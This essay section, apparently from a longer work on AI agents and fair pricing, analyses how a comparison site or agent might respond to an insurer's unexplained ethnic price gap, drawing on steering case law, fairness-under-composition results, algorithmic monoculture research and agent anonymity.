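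## Whether the agent should route around a discriminatory provider

A comparison site that finds an unexplained gap in insurer A's prices can tell its users about it. It can also route around A, which means avoiding A when choosing which insurers to consult, show or recommend. Its other options are to withhold some of the user's data from A, refuse to complete purchases from A, or report A to a regulator.

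The table shows how each response would affect the user, whom A quotes 900, and the driver from the other ethnic group, whom A quotes 780. B charges each driver 950, and C charges each 1,010. Insurer D is new, and the site hasn't asked it for quotes yet. It would charge either driver 860.

| Response | The user pays | The other driver pays | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay the quotes unchanged | 900 | 780 | None |
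| Ask D as well | 860 | 780 | Loses the user unless it quotes less than 860 |
| Rank A below B | 900 or 950 | 780 or 950 | Loses some customers from both groups |
| Drop A for everyone | 950 | 950 | Loses all the site's customers |
| Drop A only for people it overcharges | 950 | 780 | Loses only the customers it overcharges |
| Withhold data that A doesn't need | 900 or less | 780 or more | May find it harder to tell the groups apart |
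| Refuse to buy from A | 900 from A directly, or 950 | 780 from A directly, or 950 | Little |
| Report A to a regulator | 900 for now | 780 for now | Could end the surcharge for everyone |

### A wider search and the alternatives

Asking D for a quote saves the user 40 immediately and costs the other driver nothing. It also pressures A to lower the surcharge, because A can keep this user only by quoting less than 860, which would cut the surcharge from 120 to under 80. The site doesn't have to accuse A of anything, so if its suspicion is wrong, A just faces one more competitor.

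A wider search sends the user's details to more insurers. With loans, a full application can leave a mark on the user's credit file, so the agent should use eligibility checks that don't, where lenders offer them. The site may also have less information about D than about A. If D charges the other driver 700, the user saves 40 by switching but moves to an insurer that discriminates more.

Ranking A below B is harder to defend. If the site says it sorts by price, that claim is now false, and people who take the first quote will pay more without having decided to. The user would pay 50 more and the other driver 170 more. The site could instead use its findings to break ties between insurers with nearly the same price.

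Dropping A for everyone costs the user 50 and the other driver 170. These costs could grow, because B's closest rival would then be C and B could raise its price to just under 1,010. Once the site has D, dropping A makes no difference to the user, who would buy from D anyway, but it costs the other driver 80. The site would then need some other reason to drop A, such as putting pressure on A or not wanting to earn commission from its surcharge.

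The US housing department's regulation *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989) bars a company that steps in to correct someone else's discrimination from penalising or harming the victim in the process, for example by evicting them. The rule doesn't cover car insurance, and losing one quote is far less serious than eviction, but a site that removes a quote and so makes an overcharged driver pay another 50 is making a similar mistake.

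An assistant could also show A's quote but refuse to buy the policy. This would end its part in the sale, which matters on some accounts of complicity, but the user could still buy the policy from A for the same 900. If the user has given the assistant standing permission to buy and then stopped paying attention, a refusal could leave them without cover. In that case, the assistant should ask the user what to do.

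Reporting A costs the user nothing. It could also help people who never use the site, because a regulator can demand A's formula and claims data. The site should give A a chance to explain before reporting it, and should send the regulator totals rather than users' records.

Reports to a regulator can take a long time to have any effect. In Italy, birthplace still affected car insurance prices nearly ten years after the regulator asked insurers to stop using it. A regulator also needs a law to enforce. Colorado's insurance regulator has one that covers unintended disparities, but the federal consumer bureau no longer treats an unintended disparity in car loans as a violation. So for someone who needs insurance this week, a report can't replace a wider search.

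### Dropping A only for the people it overcharges

If the site hid A only from the people it overcharges, instead of dropping it for everyone, the other driver would keep the quote of 780 and A would still lose the customers it mistreats. But the site would be deciding what to show people because of their ethnicity. Lawyers use the term "steering" for directing people towards or away from options because of a protected characteristic, and American courts have mostly dealt with it in cases about estate agents.

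Bellwood, a suburb of Chicago, was once all white, but by 1987 its population was 45 per cent Black. The village suspected estate agents of steering, which means sending Black buyers to Bellwood and white buyers to the suburbs around it. It could sue because the Supreme Court had decided in 1979 that a community can be an indirect victim of steering, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago. Investigators sent 28 couples, posing as buyers, to the agency Raj Realty. Its agents mainly showed the Black couples homes in Bellwood and the white couples homes in the white suburbs.

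A jury found against the agency, but in *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jurors that they didn't need to find an intention to discriminate. Posner (1990), writing for the court, took steering to mean treating customers differently because of their race, and treated a difference in where they end up as only evidence of it.

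One of Raj Realty's agents repeatedly took the listings book from a Black couple and turned it back to the Bellwood pages. The court cleared him because nothing showed that he treated white customers differently. But Posner also held that a person can discriminate without prejudice. An estate agent who obeys a seller's instruction not to show a house to Black buyers discriminates against them, whatever the agent thinks of them.

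A comparison site that hid A from one ethnic group would fail this test, even if it meant well, because it would be using ethnicity to decide who sees the cheapest quote. It would also help an insurer that wanted no customers from that group.

The site would also make mistakes, because it usually has to guess users' ethnicity. Suppose it has 1,000 users from each group and guesses wrong for one in five. It hides A from 800 people A overcharges, who each pay 50 more as a result, and from 200 people A doesn't overcharge, who each pay 170 more. Together they pay 74,000 more a year. The other 200 people A overcharges still see its quotes.

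These rulings concern the Fair Housing Act, which doesn't apply to car insurance. For car insurance, the site's legal risk would come from the 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts. The Fair Housing Act is more relevant to home insurance, because HUD's regulation lists providing property insurance differently by race among the practices the act prohibits. The regulation also forbids exaggerating a home's drawbacks to discourage people from buying it because of their race. A site that warned only some ethnic groups about A could face a similar complaint, so it should show everyone the same notice.

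### Whether one rule for all users avoids the problem

If the site drops A for everyone because of how A sets its prices, it isn't treating any user differently because of ethnicity. Posner wrote that a broker who treats all customers the same, regardless of race, is not liable.

The rule could still have a disparate impact, for example if A is the only home insurer that covers older flats in a mostly minority neighbourhood. Posner couldn't imagine how a disparate impact claim would work against a broker who honestly served customers' preferences. He contrasted such a broker with a town making zoning decisions, and a large site's selection policy is more like the town's decisions. The Supreme Court has since accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and HUD's regulation still provided for them in July 2026. Before dropping A, the site should check who would be left with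 few or no quotes.

Users can also choose for themselves whether to avoid an insurer. In an example Posner discusses, a Black buyer asks to live in an integrated area, and an estate agent then shows the buyer only homes there. This isn't steering, provided the estate agent would have been equally helpful if the buyer had asked for a white area. A comparison site could likewise offer every user a filter that leaves out insurers with unexplained price gaps. If one ethnic group uses the filter more, the difference comes from what those users want.

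### The case for taking ethnicity into account

A rule that ignores ethnicity can leave the surcharge in place. Suppose each request for a quote costs the site money, so it can ask D on behalf of only some users. The other driver already has a quote of 780 and gains nothing from D. The extra requests would do the most good for people whom A overcharges, and making them for those people takes no quote away from anyone else. It seems odd to reject this as unequal treatment when A has already treated the two groups unequally.

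An American court accepted a related argument about housing. A non-profit was selling three renovated houses in a mostly Black area of Park Forest, another suburb of Chicago. Its plan required the estate agent to make special efforts to reach white buyers, such as advertising in newspapers with mainly white readers, but forbade limiting any client's choices because of race. The local estate agents' association believed the plan involved racial steering and took the houses off its shared listings. Coffey (1991), in *South-Suburban Housing Center v. Greater South Suburban Board of Realtors*, writing for the same appeals court as Posner, held that the Fair Housing Act permitted the plan.

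The plan told more people about the houses without hiding any from Black buyers. Similarly, asking D on behalf of people A overcharges would give them another choice, while hiding A from them would take one away. But the law has become less favorable to race-conscious help since 1991. In 2024, another federal appeals court relied on the 1866 law to temporarily block a venture fund's grant contest open only to Black women.

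The credit act allows special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to economically disadvantaged groups or meet special social needs, according to the consumer group NCLC. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for these programmes. NCLC thinks the change practically eliminates for-profit lenders' ability to offer them. An agent can still tell users about programmes open to them, including those of non-profit lenders.

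The site can often get most of the benefit without guessing anyone's ethnicity. A undercuts B by 170 for the other driver but by only 50 for this user. If the site knows from its records how much A usually undercuts B for similar cars and driving records, it could ask D for a quote whenever the discount is smaller than usual. This would help people whom A overcharges for any reason, including those whose ethnicity the site would have guessed wrong. It wouldn't work if A overcharged nearly everyone on the site, because the small discount would look normal. When requests are cheap, the site should ask D for a quote for everyone.

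### When each lender is fair but the search is not

Routing around a provider makes sense only if that provider is the source of the problem. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that a system can produce a gap between groups even when each of its parts is fair on its own.

Their example can describe loans. Suppose each lender approves 75 per cent of applicants in both groups. In group 0, every applicant has a 75 per cent chance of approval from each lender. In group 1, half the applicants are certain to be approved and half have a 50 per cent chance. If two lenders decide independently, the share of group 0 with at least one approval is 1 − 0.25², or 93.75 per cent. In group 1 it is the average of 100 and 75 per cent, or 87.5 per cent. The last two rows extend the example.

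| Lenders asked | Group 0 with an approval | Group 1 with an approval | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 2.7 |

An agent that saw the gap of 6.3 points could easily suspect one of the two lenders. Dropping either lender would close the gap but leave both groups worse off, while asking more lenders would shrink it. Dwork and Ilvento also point out that the second application brings individual applicants' chances closer together, since the chances of the weaker half of group 1 rise from 50 to 75 per cent. They regard some failures of this kind as a technicality. Prices can behave similarly, because shopping around helps people more when their quotes vary more between insurers.

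Dwork and Ilvento's result about competition for attention is more troubling for an assistant that has room to show only one offer. Suppose a mortgage lender and a shop both want the space, and the shop bids more for women. Women will see the mortgage less often than equally qualified men, even if the lender treats men and women alike. The company that runs the assistant causes this by the way it chooses between the offers. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking the type of offer at random and then applying that advertiser's own fair rule, though each advertiser then reaches fewer people.

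Combining results can also hide unfairness. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that employers had screened with software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a separate model for each position either recommended them or didn't. Overall, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American employment guidelines treat a significant gap as a warning sign when the ratio is below 0.8. But among the positions that could be tested separately, about a tenth had a significant gap and a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

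A site therefore has to check each provider's results as well as what its users end up with, since either can look fair when the other doesn't.

### When every company uses the same score

Asking D helps only if D judges the user differently from A. If all four insurers bought the same biased score and used it in the same way, all four quotes would include the surcharge. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

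Loan applicants can be much more likely to be refused by every lender when the lenders use the same score. If five lenders each refuse 40 per cent of applicants and decide independently, about 1 per cent of applicants are refused by all five. If all five use the same score with the same cut-off, 40 per cent are.

American lenders rely on shared scoring systems more than car insurers do, since insurers generally compute their own scores. According to *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), lenders have historically relied mainly on one credit score, FICO, though its rival VantageScore is growing. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) analysed mortgage applications in six large states and found that two automated systems, run by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled 80 to 90 per cent of the applications that went through any such system between 2019 and 2022. More than half of the lenders using these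 systems sent over 90 per cent of their decisions through one of them. These figures show how much lenders rely on the same systems, not whether those systems discriminate.

Companies share models partly because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes, few decision-makers can afford to build their own automated systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that even separate models produce more similar outcomes when they share components such as training data. Car insurers that build their own scores from the same credit files could be an example.

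On the other hand, companies can use the same product differently. In the CoreLogic case, as the Second Circuit described it, each landlord chose which criminal records counted, so one landlord might have accepted a tenant whom another rejected.

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from Bommasani and colleagues. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, pymetrics software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, which is more than expected by chance. But in an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large American firms, the number of people rejected by every firm was close to what independent decisions would produce. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each person got at least one recommendation. Under realistic assumptions, though, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere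 below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

This evidence comes from hiring, where a model's negative recommendation didn't always determine the employer's decision. Still, it suggests that a wider search can help even when one vendor dominates, as long as that vendor's models differ. A wider search takes more applications, but an AI agent can submit them much more easily than a person can.

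In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people worry too much about exclusion. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will go without however many algorithms the employers use, though a shared algorithm may change which ten. They accept that the argument fails when companies take everyone above a fixed score, because different algorithms then give people more chances to pass. Loans and insurance seem closer to that case, since a lender can usually approve one more good applicant without refusing another.

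They also argue that a single shared algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many interacting ones, and that correcting it would help applicants everywhere. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that sharing also makes outcomes depend less on how many applications each person submits. This matters because people with more money and time can often apply more widely. Cheap AI agents could reduce that inequality too, though only for people who have them.

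Lenders might not abandon a shared credit score on their own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire one after the other. Each can use its own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and is exposed to the same errors, whereas its own ranking would give an independent judgement. They proved that each firm can be better off choosing the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

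The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper bound on it in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. But these results concern average quality, and a small average loss can still mean a large loss for the few people whose shared score is wrong.

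When companies across a market use the same biased score, excluding individual companies is pointless. An agent can look for a provider that uses different information, such as an insurer that measures how people drive. It can also help the user correct errors in their credit file, which improves every quote that depends on it. Complaints should focus on the company that produces the score, and the regulator has only one model to examine.

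### Hiding who the user is

If an insurer doesn't know who is asking, it can't charge them more because of their ethnicity. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Private Again* (2026) that AI agents could bring this anonymity back to ordinary shopping. An agent can buy through its own account, pay with a single-use card and have the goods sent to a parcel locker. The shop sees no name, purchase history or home address, so it has no proxies for race.

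Mukherjee and Chang argue that the same anonymity removes the evidence needed to prove discrimination. Someone who claims disparate treatment has to show that the seller treated a similar person from another group better, but the seller now sees only indistinguishable agents. A disparate impact claim needs figures for each group, and the seller has none. American courts also expect plaintiffs to state specific facts before they can demand a company's records, so most cases would end before anyone could look for evidence.

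This matters little if the shop can't discriminate, because then there is nothing to sue over. But Mukherjee and Chang's argument about prevention holds only if the agent is a "genuine shell", and a device's settings, payment details or a delivery address might reveal who the user is. The worst outcome would be an agent that reveals enough for the seller to guess the user's ethnicity but keeps too few records for anyone to prove discrimination. A neutral rule can also burden one group even when the seller knows nothing about its customers, for example if the shop charges more for a payment method which that group uses more.

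Mukherjee and Chang also worry about people without agents, because people with money and technical skill would probably get this protection first, while sellers continued to profile everyone else. They suggest that governments could provide or subsidise such agents.

The argument is mainly about shops, and it works much less well for car insurance. An insurer covers a particular driver and car, and needs to know about past accidents to estimate the cost. An agent can't make up the answers. In Britain, an insurer can refuse every claim on a policy if the customer deliberately or recklessly gave false information, so a driver who saved £120 by hiding an address could lose far more after an accident.

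An agent can still disclose less by leaving optional questions blank, withholding the user's spending history and asking for estimates before giving a name. This might help if A's model infers ethnicity from data that it doesn't need. Hiding the name would probably achieve little in Britain and Ireland, where quotes didn't depend on it in the tests described earlier. If the surcharge comes from the postcode, the agent can't avoid it, because the insurer needs to know where the driver keeps the car.

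Even if insurers made the postcode optional, withholding it might not work for long. In the two-postcode example without traffic, an insurer that knew nobody's postcode would charge everyone 500, the same as the discrimination-free price. But drivers in Q could get 440 by disclosing their postcode, and an agent loyal to one of them would do so. The insurer would then work out that everyone who withheld their postcode lived in P and charge them 560. Withholding protects the drivers in P only if the drivers in Q do it too, and getting them to do so would probably take a law.

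Staying anonymous is even harder when applying for credit. As Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, American banks must verify their customers' identities. A lender also can't look up a credit history without knowing whose it is.

Mortgage lending, however, shows how to preserve evidence of discrimination. American lenders generally may not ask about race, but mortgage lenders must record it for the government, which makes their decisions much easier to study. A comparison site could similarly give insurers only what they need to set a price and store users' ethnicity with a trusted third party.

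Sellers may respond by refusing to deal with agents. Mukherjee and Chang compare such refusals to laws that once required free Black Americans to carry papers. The comparison has some force for a shop that wants a customer's identity only to profile them, but it goes too far for an insurer, which has to know whose accidents it will pay for.

### Whether dropping an insurer changes its prices

Dropping A is easier to justify if threatening to do so would make A change its prices. Suppose the site brings A 1,000 customers from each group, and A earns 40 on each before the surcharge. A then makes 200,000 a year through the site, including 120,000 from the surcharge. If the site threatens to drop A unless A ends the surcharge for the site's users, A should agree, because it would still make 80,000 a year.

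A has much less reason to end the surcharge everywhere. If the site supplies only a fifth of the customers who pay it, ending it for all of them would cost A 600,000, three times what it would lose by leaving the site. A special deal for the site's users would protect them but leave 4,000 other people paying the surcharge. A could also charge all of the site's customers 840, which would keep its revenue from the site the same, but drivers who don't pay the surcharge now would each pay 60 more.

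In these invented figures, the surcharge is pure profit. If A's prices follow claims costs through a proxy such as postcode, A could lose money by changing them when its competitors don't, as the two-postcode example showed. It might stop selling in some neighbourhoods instead, leaving residents with less choice. Pressure from one site is therefore more likely to remove a surcharge that A doesn't need in order to cover its costs.

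Several large sites acting together would have more influence, but an agreement among them to drop A could break competition law. The American statute that leaves insurance regulation largely to the states keeps the federal ban on boycotts. A shared blacklist could also perpetuate a mistake. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated choices between two options, people who all shared the same information failed to identify the better option more often than people in separate groups. If every assistant drops A, nobody collects the quotes that would show that A was innocent or has reformed. A site that drops A should keep testing A's prices and be ready to take it back.

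Dropping A for everyone is most reasonable when A has had a chance to respond, other insurers charge little more, and there is strong evidence that A deliberately prices by ethnicity. The site in the example has found an average gap of about 8 per cent that A hasn't explained, and A is 50 cheaper than B for this user. The site should add D, keep A on the list with the same notice for everyone, and send its findings to the regulator. If the regulator finds that A set the surcharge on purpose, the site could stop recommending A to anyone but still fetch its price for users who ask.
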